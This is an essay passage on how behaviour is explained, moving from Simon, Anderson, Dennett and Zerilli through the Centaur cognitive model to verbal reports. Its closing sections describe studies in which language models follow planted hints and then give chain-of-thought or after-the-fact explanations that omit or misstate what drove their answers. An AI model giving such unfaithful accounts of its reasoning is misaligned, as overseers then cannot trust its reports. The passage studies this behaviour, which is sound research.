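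Another difficulty is that Ando and Simon's long-run description becomes useful only once the strong interactions have settled down, but a loan network passes an application through its layers once and stops, which is like watching the house for only the first few minutes. A language model does have something like a long run, since it produces text piece by piece. In the usual design, the calculations behind one piece of text affect later pieces only through the text itself. This gives a clean boundary between the text and the calculations, but it doesn't give us a simple law for the text, so we generally still have to run the network to find out what comes next.

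### The gelatin and the mould

Another option is to explain a system by its goals and ignore its insides. Simon compared this to predicting the shape of a gelatin dessert, which depends on the mould rather than the properties of gelatin. If people adapted perfectly to their surroundings, a psychologist could predict what a person would do by working out the best way to achieve the person's goals in those surroundings.

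The psychologist John Anderson, a colleague of Simon's, developed this idea in detail. He had spent fifteen years building programs that simulate thinking, but *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) argues that the findings cited in favour of such programs are weak evidence about what is inside the head and much better evidence about the world outside it. His method, rational analysis, starts with the system's goals, a model of its environment and as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits. The theorist derives the best behaviour from these, compares it with experimental results, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

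Anderson's main example was memory. He treated it as a library search that considers memories in order of how likely each is to be needed. If P is the probability that the next memory is needed, the search should stop when

P × cost of missing a needed memory < (1 − P) × cost of retrieving an unneeded one.

If missing a needed memory is 19 times as bad as retrieving an unneeded one, the search should continue until the probability that the next memory is needed falls below one in twenty. The system can estimate this probability from how often and how recently the memory has been useful, and from current cues. Anderson couldn't track when people needed each fact, so he borrowed a model of library loans in which books differ in popularity and become less popular with age. From this model he derived how recall improves with practice and worsens with time.

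Anderson explained the "fan effect" in a similar way. People take longer to recognise a sentence such as "The lawyer is in the park" if they have learned many other facts about the lawyer. In his own earlier program, this happened because a fixed amount of activation had to spread along more paths. On the rational analysis, it happens because each of n equally likely facts about the lawyer has only a 1/n chance of being the one needed. In a 1976 experiment, he had separated probability from the number of facts by varying how often he tested particular facts, and found that the effect depended on probability. He allowed that spreading activation might be how the brain tracks these probabilities, but he still located the explanation outside the head.

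### What the cook has in the refrigerator

Simon objected that optimality predicts very little until we know a lot about the person. A book on nutritionally optimal diets wouldn't let anyone predict what the Tamil cook will serve tonight. We'd need to know what is in her refrigerator and which recipes she likes. Her goals probably conflict, as speed and accuracy do in many tasks, and the best choice depends on how much each matters. She may also invent a dish that wasn't on anyone's list of alternatives.

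She won't compare every possible dinner either. People usually stop searching when they find an option that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. Suppose she would accept any dish she rates at least 7 out of 10, and would think of three dishes, rated 5, 8 and 9, in that order. She cooks the second. If the third had come to mind first, she would have cooked that instead. To predict her choice, we need her threshold and the order in which she recalls the dishes, and neither follows from the goal of making a good dinner.

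Simon called facts of this kind side conditions. They include the person's goals, knowledge and strategies, the alternatives they can think of, and the limits on their memory and calculation. He argued that an optimising theory's predictions depend as much on the side conditions as on the assumption of optimality. He also argued that if the side conditions are right, assuming only that people look for good enough answers is usually enough to predict the behaviour. There are exceptions, such as the choice between a ten-dollar bill and a one-dollar bill, where almost everyone will take the ten.

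Anderson's theory of memory has side conditions too. It assumes that people consider memories one after another and that each retrieval takes time or effort, and both are claims about the mind rather than the environment. But the theory explains a lot with these few assumptions, and Anderson could reply that claims about the environment can be checked independently. In 1988, though, his evidence for how often people need their memories was an analogy with libraries, so some of that checking remained to be done.

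Rational analysis seems most promising for things people do constantly, such as recalling a fact, because the mind has had many chances to adapt to them. It has more trouble with unfamiliar problems. As Simon noted, people in identical circumstances use different strategies for the Tower of Hanoi, and these can't all be the best one.

### Treating a chess computer as a player

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended explanation by goals in a less demanding form. As Zerilli sets out, Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can calculate how electrons flow through it (the *physical stance*), work through its program (the *design stance*), or treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position (the *intentional stance*). An opponent who takes the intentional stance can rank the twenty or thirty legal moves and expect the computer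 to play one of the best four or so. This prediction is less exact than the others, but it takes far less work.

Dennett thought the intentional stance was more than a shortcut for predicting behaviour. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes his story of Martians who can predict the closing price of the stock market from the movements of particles. Dennett held that they would still be missing something if they didn't also see the traders as having beliefs and desires. For instance, a broker can place the same sell order by telephone or by computer. The particles move differently in each case, and a description of the particles alone doesn't show that both are orders to sell.

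The broker's belief may or may not be a definite state inside the head. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a particular belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett argued that the pattern in behaviour that lets us attribute beliefs doesn't require a similar pattern in the brain. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* outlines his example of Mary, a person; Ruth, who copies Mary's design; and Sally, who simulates Mary with a different design. All three count as the same intentional system.

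This makes the intentional stance widely applicable, but it also allows mistakes that Simon's side conditions would help us avoid. Suppose a chess computer looks only two moves ahead. Someone who knows only that its goal is to win will wrongly expect it to avoid a trap that closes on the third move.

### Beliefs and aims for a parole tool

Zerilli argues that the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and aims, is often good enough for assessing whether a machine's decision was justified. People usually explain their own official decisions this way. A judge may give a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and wants to help him reform. A council may ban tall buildings to protect a park, and nobody expects an explanation of what happened in the councillors' brains. If a machine takes over such a job, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand a deeper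 explanation from it, especially since human brains are at least as hard to inspect as neural networks.

This argument from parity would be weak if we accept people's reasons only because we can't get anything better. Zerilli therefore gives a second argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison. A useful explanation of a decision has to be brief enough for the affected person to understand and let someone predict the system's outputs much better than chance, including for new inputs. Prediction alone isn't enough, because someone could simulate an agent perfectly without learning why it does anything. But Zerilli holds that an explanation with both features can be acceptable even if it is idealised and doesn't match the network's internal states.

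For a network, the beliefs would be the facts in the input and the generalisations it has learned. Zerilli imagines a parole tool that classes a prisoner as high risk if the seriousness of the offence is above 8 and the prisoner is over 21. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old with an offence of seriousness 7 will count as low risk. Real tools can be nearly as predictable. Zerilli cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's finding that a person's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the output of a tool with 137 variables, though the tool was probably not a neural network.

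Such beliefs can also reveal a bad decision. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. The short explanation "It believes that snow means a wolf" is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

The machine's aims contribute much less. Zerilli concedes that such systems have rather trivial desires, since a parole tool just "wants" to assign risk scores, and he considers it safe to assume that the tool has no ulterior motives. That assumption is reasonable for a program that outputs only a score, but would be risky for a language model that can write its own account of its aims.

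Zerilli names several situations that call for a deeper explanation:

- The attributed beliefs don't predict the system's behaviour reliably.
- The system is so simple that it hardly makes decisions at all. A full account of it is then usually easy to give.
- The belief is clear, but nobody knows what to make of it. A medical system might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia. This looks absurd until one learns that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. For some correlations nobody finds such an account, and even a detailed explanation of the system may not settle whether to trust it.
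- Someone needs to repair, control or improve the system.

### One aim, two loan programs

Simon's objection still applies to this account, because many systems with the same aim can behave alike until conditions change and then act differently. A second bank might use the same scorer as the first, except that it gives the two points for owning a home instead of for living in a favoured postcode. If, until now, every applicant from a favoured postcode has owned a home and no other applicant has, the two programs have made the same decision about every applicant. We could describe both as aiming to lend to people who will repay, and as believing that people in the favoured postcodes are more likely to do so.

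Then a developer builds rental flats in one of those postcodes. A tenant who is not over 40 applies, with an income of 30,000 and no missed payments. The first program scores the application 9 + 2 = 11 and approves the loan. The second scores it 9 and refuses the loan.

Zerilli can reply that the programs had different beliefs all along, and that we attributed the wrong one to the second bank. That's true, but the beliefs then play the same role as Simon's side conditions, and we can't infer from the shared aim which belief is the right one to attribute. Zerilli's demand for accurate predictions on new inputs helps only if some of those inputs separate postcode from home ownership. A thousand more applications from before the flats were built would have made the mistaken explanation look better.

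He discusses a similar case, in which an explanation of a parole tool cites race although the tool uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. He considers the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It may well be valuable to someone auditing the tool's effects on different groups, but it is less useful to a person deciding what to do next. If a refused applicant at the second bank rents a flat in a favoured postcode because of the explanation, they will get no extra points.

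## When a model that predicts behaviour also explains it

Anyone who could read the second bank's program would know that it rewards home ownership. Psychologists can't read a person this way, so they have to invent a program instead. Simon himself raised the objection that a program has so many adjustable parts that its author might keep changing it until it fitted any data.

He thought the objection contained a sound warning, and replied that the more data points a theory explains for each of its degrees of freedom (the things a theorist can adjust to improve the fit), the more we should trust it. In a program made of productions, he counted each production as one degree of freedom. Someone thinking aloud produces a phrase every two or three seconds, so a ten-minute record, called a verbal protocol, contains about 240 phrases. If a program with 20 productions accounts for nearly all of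 them, it explains about twelve data points per production, which would be hard to achieve by tinkering.

The order of the phrases also matters. Each production affects which one fires next, so a program has to get the whole sequence right. Simon complained that the usual practice of averaging over many people destroys that sequence.

He admitted that psychologists had no standard test of how well a program fits. He considered significance tests inappropriate, and the percentage of variance explained doesn't account for degrees of freedom. Counting productions is also a rough measure, because one production may have a single condition and another may have four.

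### Two scorers that agree on every applicant

Even a perfect fit shows only that the program's processes are sufficient. As with the Logic Theorist, people may be using different ones.

Suppose every applicant to the first bank has an income that is a multiple of 10,000, from 0 to 100,000, and at most five missed payments. There are then 11 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 264 possible applications. A clerk runs them all through the formula and writes the decisions in a table, and the bank installs a new program that just looks up the applicant's row. The two programs give the same decision for every applicant.

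The formula has five adjustable numbers (four multipliers and the cut-off), so it accounts for about 53 decisions per number. The table has one entry for each decision. Someone who had seen only the decisions would be right to prefer the formula as a theory, but it would be a false account of how the bank now decides. The difference would show up if the bank stopped giving points for postcodes, which would take one edit to the formula but require someone to find and change eight rows in the table.

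John Anderson made a general argument of this kind in 1978, when psychologists were debating whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. He argued that behaviour alone couldn't settle this, because a theory always pairs a representation with a process that works on it, and a change to the process can make up for a change to the representation.

Arithmetic gives a simple case. One machine stores numbers and multiplies them, and another stores their logarithms and adds those. Asked for 100 × 1,000, the second machine adds 2 and 3 and converts the 5 back into 100,000. More generally, if f translates the old representation into the new one and can be reversed, the new process can be

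new process(x) = f(old process(f⁻¹(x))).

The procedure is to translate back, do what the old theory did, and translate again. The outputs will match the old theory's, whatever its process was. With logarithms, this roundabout procedure simplifies to addition.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted psychologists to require more of a model than matching outputs. He called for *strong equivalence*, in which the model goes through the same steps as the person, using the same basic operations. Response times can be evidence of strong equivalence. The formula takes the same number of steps for every applicant, while a program that reads the table from the top takes longer to reach the lower rows. But a program with a well-indexed table could find every row about equally fast, so response times can rule out some programs without leaving only one.

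There is also a limit to how closely we can require a model to resemble a person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites Pylyshyn's 1979 remark that any computer program with the right outputs is acceptable if we place no restrictions on the model, while imposing every possible restriction means reproducing a whole human being.

### Centaur

A language model called Centaur has revived these old arguments. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights, and describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in English, giving the instructions and then everything each participant saw and did. In one gambling task, the text records that the participant pressed C and lost eight points. The collection, called Psych-101, covers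 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices.

Binz and colleagues kept Llama's weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained the new weights so that the model gave a higher probability to what each participant chose. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's choice. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

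| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. In the task with the new story, people choose a vehicle that usually takes them to a particular place, where they choose again and may find treasure. The vehicles were spaceships in the training data and magic carpets in the test. Psych-101 contains no gambling tasks with exactly three options, and Binz and colleagues deliberately left out logical reasoning.

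The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models because each had to use the same parameter values for everybody. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Still, the results on altered tasks are impressive, and a table of memorised answers could not have produced them.

Centaur does very badly on Simon's ratio of data to parameters. It has about 105 million new weights, or ten for every recorded choice, not counting the 70 billion in its base model. But Simon wanted a high ratio because it guards against adjusting a theory until it fits, and testing on new people guards against that more directly.

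*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises another version of the worry about flexibility, that Centaur could model almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. Binz and colleagues had run a related check, using a study in which participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent. Like the original participants, Centaur did well with people (64 per cent correct) and badly with the agent (35 per cent), so the finished model has some specifically human habits. But the objection is about the method, and Llama trained on ten million choices by artificial agents would presumably predict artificial agents well.

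### Taking the task away

If Centaur predicts people's choices by working through the task as they do, it should do badly when it doesn't know what the task is. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it still beat the specialised models when it wasn't given the task. In other tests, they removed the history of earlier choices, and it did worse than those models. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

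Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three changes to its input:

- With the instructions removed but the record of the session left in, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order always to answer J, it again beat them on all four.
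- With everything removed except the list of choices, it beat them on two of the four.

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it was using the task to some extent. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The order to answer J is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the record shows the participant repeatedly pressing other keys, so a sensible human reader would ignore the order too. The test that provides only a list of choices is stronger evidence, because nobody could work out from such a list what the person was trying to do.

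Binz and colleagues had found something similar. In two experiments, they asked Centaur to predict each response without seeing the others. It then only matched the specialised models and reached roughly half of the best score they estimated to be possible. With the earlier responses included, it scored well above that estimate, and they attributed this to patterns that depend on context. These patterns are real features of human behaviour, and a full theory should cover them. But knowing that someone tends to repeat a choice doesn't explain why they made it the first time.

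### Letting the model choose for itself

Predicting the next choice from a person's earlier ones is also easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and the other does for the next 50. A player sticks with the first machine for 55 rounds and uses the second for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices, but a program that used this rule to make its own choices would never switch machines.

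Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a task like this, feeding its own choices back to it. Centaur adapted only weakly when the machines changed over, and in some runs it stuck with the same machine throughout. Llama was worse at predicting but behaved more like the simulated learner used for comparison. Centaur also made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test in which the player has to notice unannounced rule changes.

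The two teams reached different conclusions on a third task. The task gives people either one or six free choices between two slot machines, and people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own here too, and reported that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine as the rounds went by, and didn't find the human pattern. Both results can be right, since two players can earn similar totals in different ways.

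By Simon's standard, these failures matter more than the prediction scores. He asked for a program that produces the behaviour step by step, and a model that needs a person's last move to predict the next one is given much of the sequence instead of producing it.

### Human limits and human steps

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur isn't constrained by the most basic limits of the human mind. They found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond, as O'Grady (2025) reported for *Science* in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

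Binz and colleagues found that Centaur could help predict how long people take to respond. They used an established law that people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain, and calculated the uncertainty from Centaur's probabilities. Together with allowances for differences between people, this accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in response times, against 77 per cent with the specialised models. But the network does much the same amount of calculation for an easy choice as for a hard one. The predicted delay comes from the added law, so this isn't evidence of strong equivalence.

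Da Pelo and colleagues compared Centaur with a standard theory of how people learn the spaceship task. On this theory, people adjust their expectations after each reward, work out where each spaceship is likely to lead, and keep a few items in a limited memory. Centaur got one sixth of the available marks, for retaining information between steps. Its weights don't change during the task, and its memory has no comparable limit. It also got no marks for working out where the spaceships lead, because nothing in its design explicitly does this. That judgement seems premature, because a trained network may carry out a calculation that nobody designed, and finding out would take experiments on its internal parts.

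Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five other language models information about the task without training them on Psych-101, and these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is approximate, because they had to estimate the probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times. The result suggests that a good fit on this task is not hard to get. It doesn't show that different mechanisms produced the fit, since all six are large language models and may work in much the same way inside.

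The most sweeping criticism, from Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), draws directly on Pylyshyn. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* imagines a demon that can perfectly compare any two tasks, including the procedures used to carry them out. Psych-101's 160 experiments make 12,720 pairs, and the demon would judge every pair identical for Centaur, because Centaur always reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues, without ever taking part in the experiment itself.

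This argument may apply too widely, because a computer running Simon's productions also does the same thing every time: it finds a rule whose conditions hold and fires it. Simon would have said that the interesting differences are at a higher level, in the goals and rules for each task. Centaur might have such a level too, but nobody has yet described one.

### The small model that Centaur helped to find

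Centaur predicts human choices very well but, by Simon's criteria, does not yet explain them. Simon wanted the numbers in a model to measure something about how a person is built, such as how fast they can pronounce a syllable, and we can't say what any of Centaur's weights measure. Binz and colleagues don't claim that Centaur explains human choices, and they describe turning it into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

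Some critics complain that such work replaces one black box with another. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, notes that these critics counted predictive accuracy in favour of hand-designed models, so they need to say why it no longer counts. One answer is that a hand-designed model is based on a hypothesis stated in advance, and accurate predictions support that hypothesis. When Centaur predicts well, it isn't clear which hypothesis about people its predictions support.

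Binz and colleagues showed one way around this. They re-examined an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who varied in reliability, had rated each one positively. They gave the records to the language model DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and measured its misfit with a score that adds a penalty for each adjustable number, the sort of correction Simon had wanted. The formal model scored 181.7, and Centaur scored 72.5.

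They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted much better. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a blend:

product's score = σ × (expert-weighted ratings) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings).

The model gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. It then combines the weighted ratings with a simple count of the experts who like each product, using a number σ between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. The weighted ratings get weight σ and the counts get 1 − σ. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, and all but the first like product B. The weighted ratings are 1.125 for A and 0.875 for B, while the counts are 2 and 3. Someone whose σ is above 0.8 will lean towards A, and someone whose σ is below 0.8 will lean towards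 B. A person can read this model, and it scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

It is a much better candidate for an explanation than Centaur, but Anderson's argument applies to it too. A person might blend the two scores every time, or follow the best expert on some choices and count ratings on others. Choices alone may not be enough to distinguish these processes, but a record of which ratings the person looked at, or of what they said while deciding, might be.

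## What people and machines report about their own reasoning

Blending expert ratings with a simple count involves different steps from switching between the two, so what people say while deciding might show which they are doing. Simon relied on verbal protocols, which are records of people thinking aloud, largely because they keep the order of a person's steps. Averaging over many people loses that order.

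Suppose ten loan officers check an applicant's income, then the payment record, then the employer, and another ten check them in reverse order. Averaged over all 20, half check income and half check the employer at both the first and last steps, and all check the payment record second. The averages would be the same if every officer instead finished by rechecking what they checked first. Only the individual sequences distinguish the two cases, and Simon thought that verbal protocols and records of eye movements were almost the only data that preserve them.

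He didn't regard this as a return to introspection, in which psychologists trust people's observations of their own minds, because a protocol is behaviour, like a chess move or a key press. A program that explains how someone solves a puzzle should also help explain what they say while solving it.

### When thinking aloud is informative

Simon developed the method with the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) pointed out that psychologists already trust some verbal reports. When people solve a problem in an experiment, the experimenter asks them for the solution instead of just asking them to raise a hand when they've finished, because it is hard to state a solution without having found it. Similarly, someone who answers "yes" when asked whether they used subgoals may be guessing, but someone who mentions, unprompted, that they were trying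 to free the largest disc has given a detail that would be hard to produce without having had that goal.

Ericsson and Simon's advice on when to trust a report depends on a simple model of memory. Whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items, and the person can say those items aloud. Some also enter long-term memory, and the person may be able to recall them later. If something never reached short-term memory, the person can only guess at it.

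Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might at various points think of the 7, the carried 3, the partial product 315 and the answer 765, and could report any of these. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory and has no intermediate steps to report. With practice, a skill that once took several reportable steps can run without any of them passing through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which makes the program faster but its intermediate results unavailable. An expert may therefore have less to report than a beginner.

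On this model, which they developed further in their book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993), a report is most informative when four conditions hold:

1. The person speaks during the task, or immediately after a short one.
2. The report covers things the person was attending to anyway.
3. The thoughts are already in words or are easy to put into words.
4. The experimenter asks for the thoughts themselves, and not for reasons, general methods or guesses about what would have happened in other circumstances.

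If these conditions hold, speaking shouldn't change the course of thinking, though it may slow it. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, people had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right choice. Forty of them thought aloud and twenty worked silently. The groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50 per cent longer.

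Asking people for reasons can change how they reason. In 1962, Gagné and Smith required some people to state a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi. These people used fewer moves than those who didn't have to, and did much better on a harder puzzle afterwards. That may be useful for teaching, but it means the reasons came from a different process than the one people normally use.

Pressing someone for an answer can also produce a false one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who played a wheel of fortune and had learned which patterns meant he would win. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that didn't fit the patterns.

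Even a good protocol leaves things out, and Ericsson and Simon accepted the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice to rely on what a protocol contains but draw no conclusions from what it omits. They had evidence that the contents match behaviour. Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule for sorting each card before placing it, and people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would in only 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that people do what they say they are about to do. It is weaker evidence that the stated rule produced the choice, since someone could pick a pile for another reason and then state a rule that fits.

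### Stockings, detergent and electric shocks

The best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people asked why they did something often apply a theory, usually one they share with the people around them, about what causes that kind of behaviour, rather than consulting any memory of how they came to do it.

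In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried glance at the interviewer.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the intended word, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used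 it.

Some of those answers may have been right. If 10 per cent give the target word without a cue, about half of the 20 per cent who gave it with the cue would probably have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by comparing the number of students who reported an influence, when asked about it directly, with the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 per cent, for words where no student reported an influence, to 244 per cent, where far more students reported one than the cue was estimated to have influenced.

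They also cited an earlier study in which people received increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill and been told it would cause palpitations and trembling, which are also common reactions to shocks. These people tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms, but only 3 of the 12 reported doing so. A typical explanation was that the person had built radios as a teenager and might have got used to shocks.

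People can also report influences that don't exist. Students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 per cent said the noise had lowered their ratings. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet. In another study, of 152 students, some read a scene from a novel with a passage describing a baby's filthy crib, and 86 per cent of them said the passage had increased the scene's emotional impact. Students who read the scene without the passage found it just as moving. When those students were then shown the passage and asked what effect it would have had, they made nearly the same mistake. Nisbett and Wilson took this agreement as evidence that both groups were relying on a shared theory about fiction rather than on memory.

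On this view, an explanation may be correct by luck. Suppose the bank's loan scorer comes with a program that writes refusal letters, and the program always gives missed payments as the reason, without checking how the scorer reached its decision. For the applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment, the letter is right, because the missed payment lowered the score from 12 to 8. The letter is wrong for an applicant with an income of 20,000, no missed payments and no extra points, whose score is 6.

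Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might do better if someone interrupted them at the crucial moment and told them to pay attention. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that the participants' sense of what the experimenters wanted could explain the data.

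### What Ericsson and Simon conceded

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies had not met their conditions. Researchers often asked their questions too late, after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. Questions such as "Why do you suppose you took more shock than average?" also encouraged people to speculate, without clearly asking them to remember anything. Some questions could not be answered from memory. No participant had compared themselves with people in another group, for instance, so none could remember why the groups differed.

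This explains the failures well, but the studies couldn't test the explanation. As Ericsson and Simon acknowledged, nobody had recorded what the participants were paying attention to, so one could only speculate about what a better procedure would have found.

The two sides also agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people can't report processes that never reach short-term memory. A shopper thinking aloud might have said "these feel softer", and the protocol would have recorded a real thought but missed the effect of position unless the shopper had noticed it.

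An experiment by Norman Maier shows how someone can remember an event correctly and still be wrong about its effect. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon noted that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step recalled the hint, as their model predicts.

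Maier first gave some people a useless hint, by twirling a weight on a cord, and then a useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part. They accurately remembered seeing the twirling weight, but it had not affected their thinking, so they must have inferred that it had. A protocol can therefore be good evidence of the steps someone went through but not of what caused them.

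### Hints that language models follow

Many language models now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles a think-aloud protocol, and researchers have tested it much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, selected the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. This experiment is better controlled than the one with the stockings, because the same model can answer the same question with and without the hint, and neither attempt affects the other, which is not possible with a shopper.

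*Lie to Me* (2026) reuses the design and gives the wording of several hints, each pointing to a wrong answer. One hint is a statement that a Stanford professor believes that answer is correct. Another is a claim that the model chose it in an earlier conversation. A third is an "answer key" hidden in what looks like data about the question.

Later models have often done better, though results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither the chain of thought nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. That is a far smaller share than Chen and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and selected their cases differently. In some cases, the model might also have given the same wrong answer without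 the hint, just as some students would have named Tide anyway.

The final answers revealed much less of the hints' influence than the chains of thought did, and someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of it. When the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before, the models mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 72.2 per cent of cases. But they mentioned the professor's opinion in both the chain of thought and the answer in 58.8 per cent of cases. They may have repeated it to the user because a professor's opinion is a respectable reason for an answer, and people also prefer to give reasons that sound plausible.

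A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may still contain real reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might lead a model into an obvious error at one point or bias its reasoning slightly throughout. Researchers can find out which happened by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and counting how often it reaches each answer. If the bias builds up gradually, no sentence has to be false, and there may be no one place where the model should have mentioned the hint.

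### Asking the model afterwards

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer. When someone asks it to explain the answer afterwards, the explanation is retrospective, and Ericsson and Simon's theory gives much less reason to trust it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59 and traced the calculation inside the network. One group of internal features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

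People have nothing to report about how they add two digits, and the same seems to be true of the model. A person might admit that the answer just came to them, but the model gave the explanation that people usually give for such sums, which would have appeared many times in its training data. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account well, because the explanation came from a general theory of how people add and would have been correct if the network had happened to add that way.

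*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge the effects of their own written reasoning. The experimenters inserted fragments into a model's chain of thought that told it to leave something out of its answer. One fragment said to avoid mentioning Einstein because certain pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name, and a more extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason. As the title indicates, such fragments changed the answers, but the models didn't acknowledge their effect. The result supports reading chains of thought, since it shows that the text can affect what a model does, but it also shows a problem with relying on what the model says afterwards.

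### Which conditions a chain of thought meets

A model's chain of thought meets Ericsson and Simon's condition about timing, because the model writes it during the task. In one way it is closer to the process than human speech is. A person can multiply 17 by 45 silently, but a language model's calculations usually affect its later text only through what it has already written, so the chain of thought serves as scratch paper as well as a report. It less clearly meets the condition that the thoughts be easy to put into words, because a network calculates with numbers and only its output is in words.

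The condition that a report cover what was already under attention applies only partly to models. If a problem is too hard to solve in the calculations behind a single piece of text, the model has to write down some intermediate results, and a reader can see them. But it can do easier steps, like the sum above, without writing them down. So the value of a chain of thought depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that amount has been growing.

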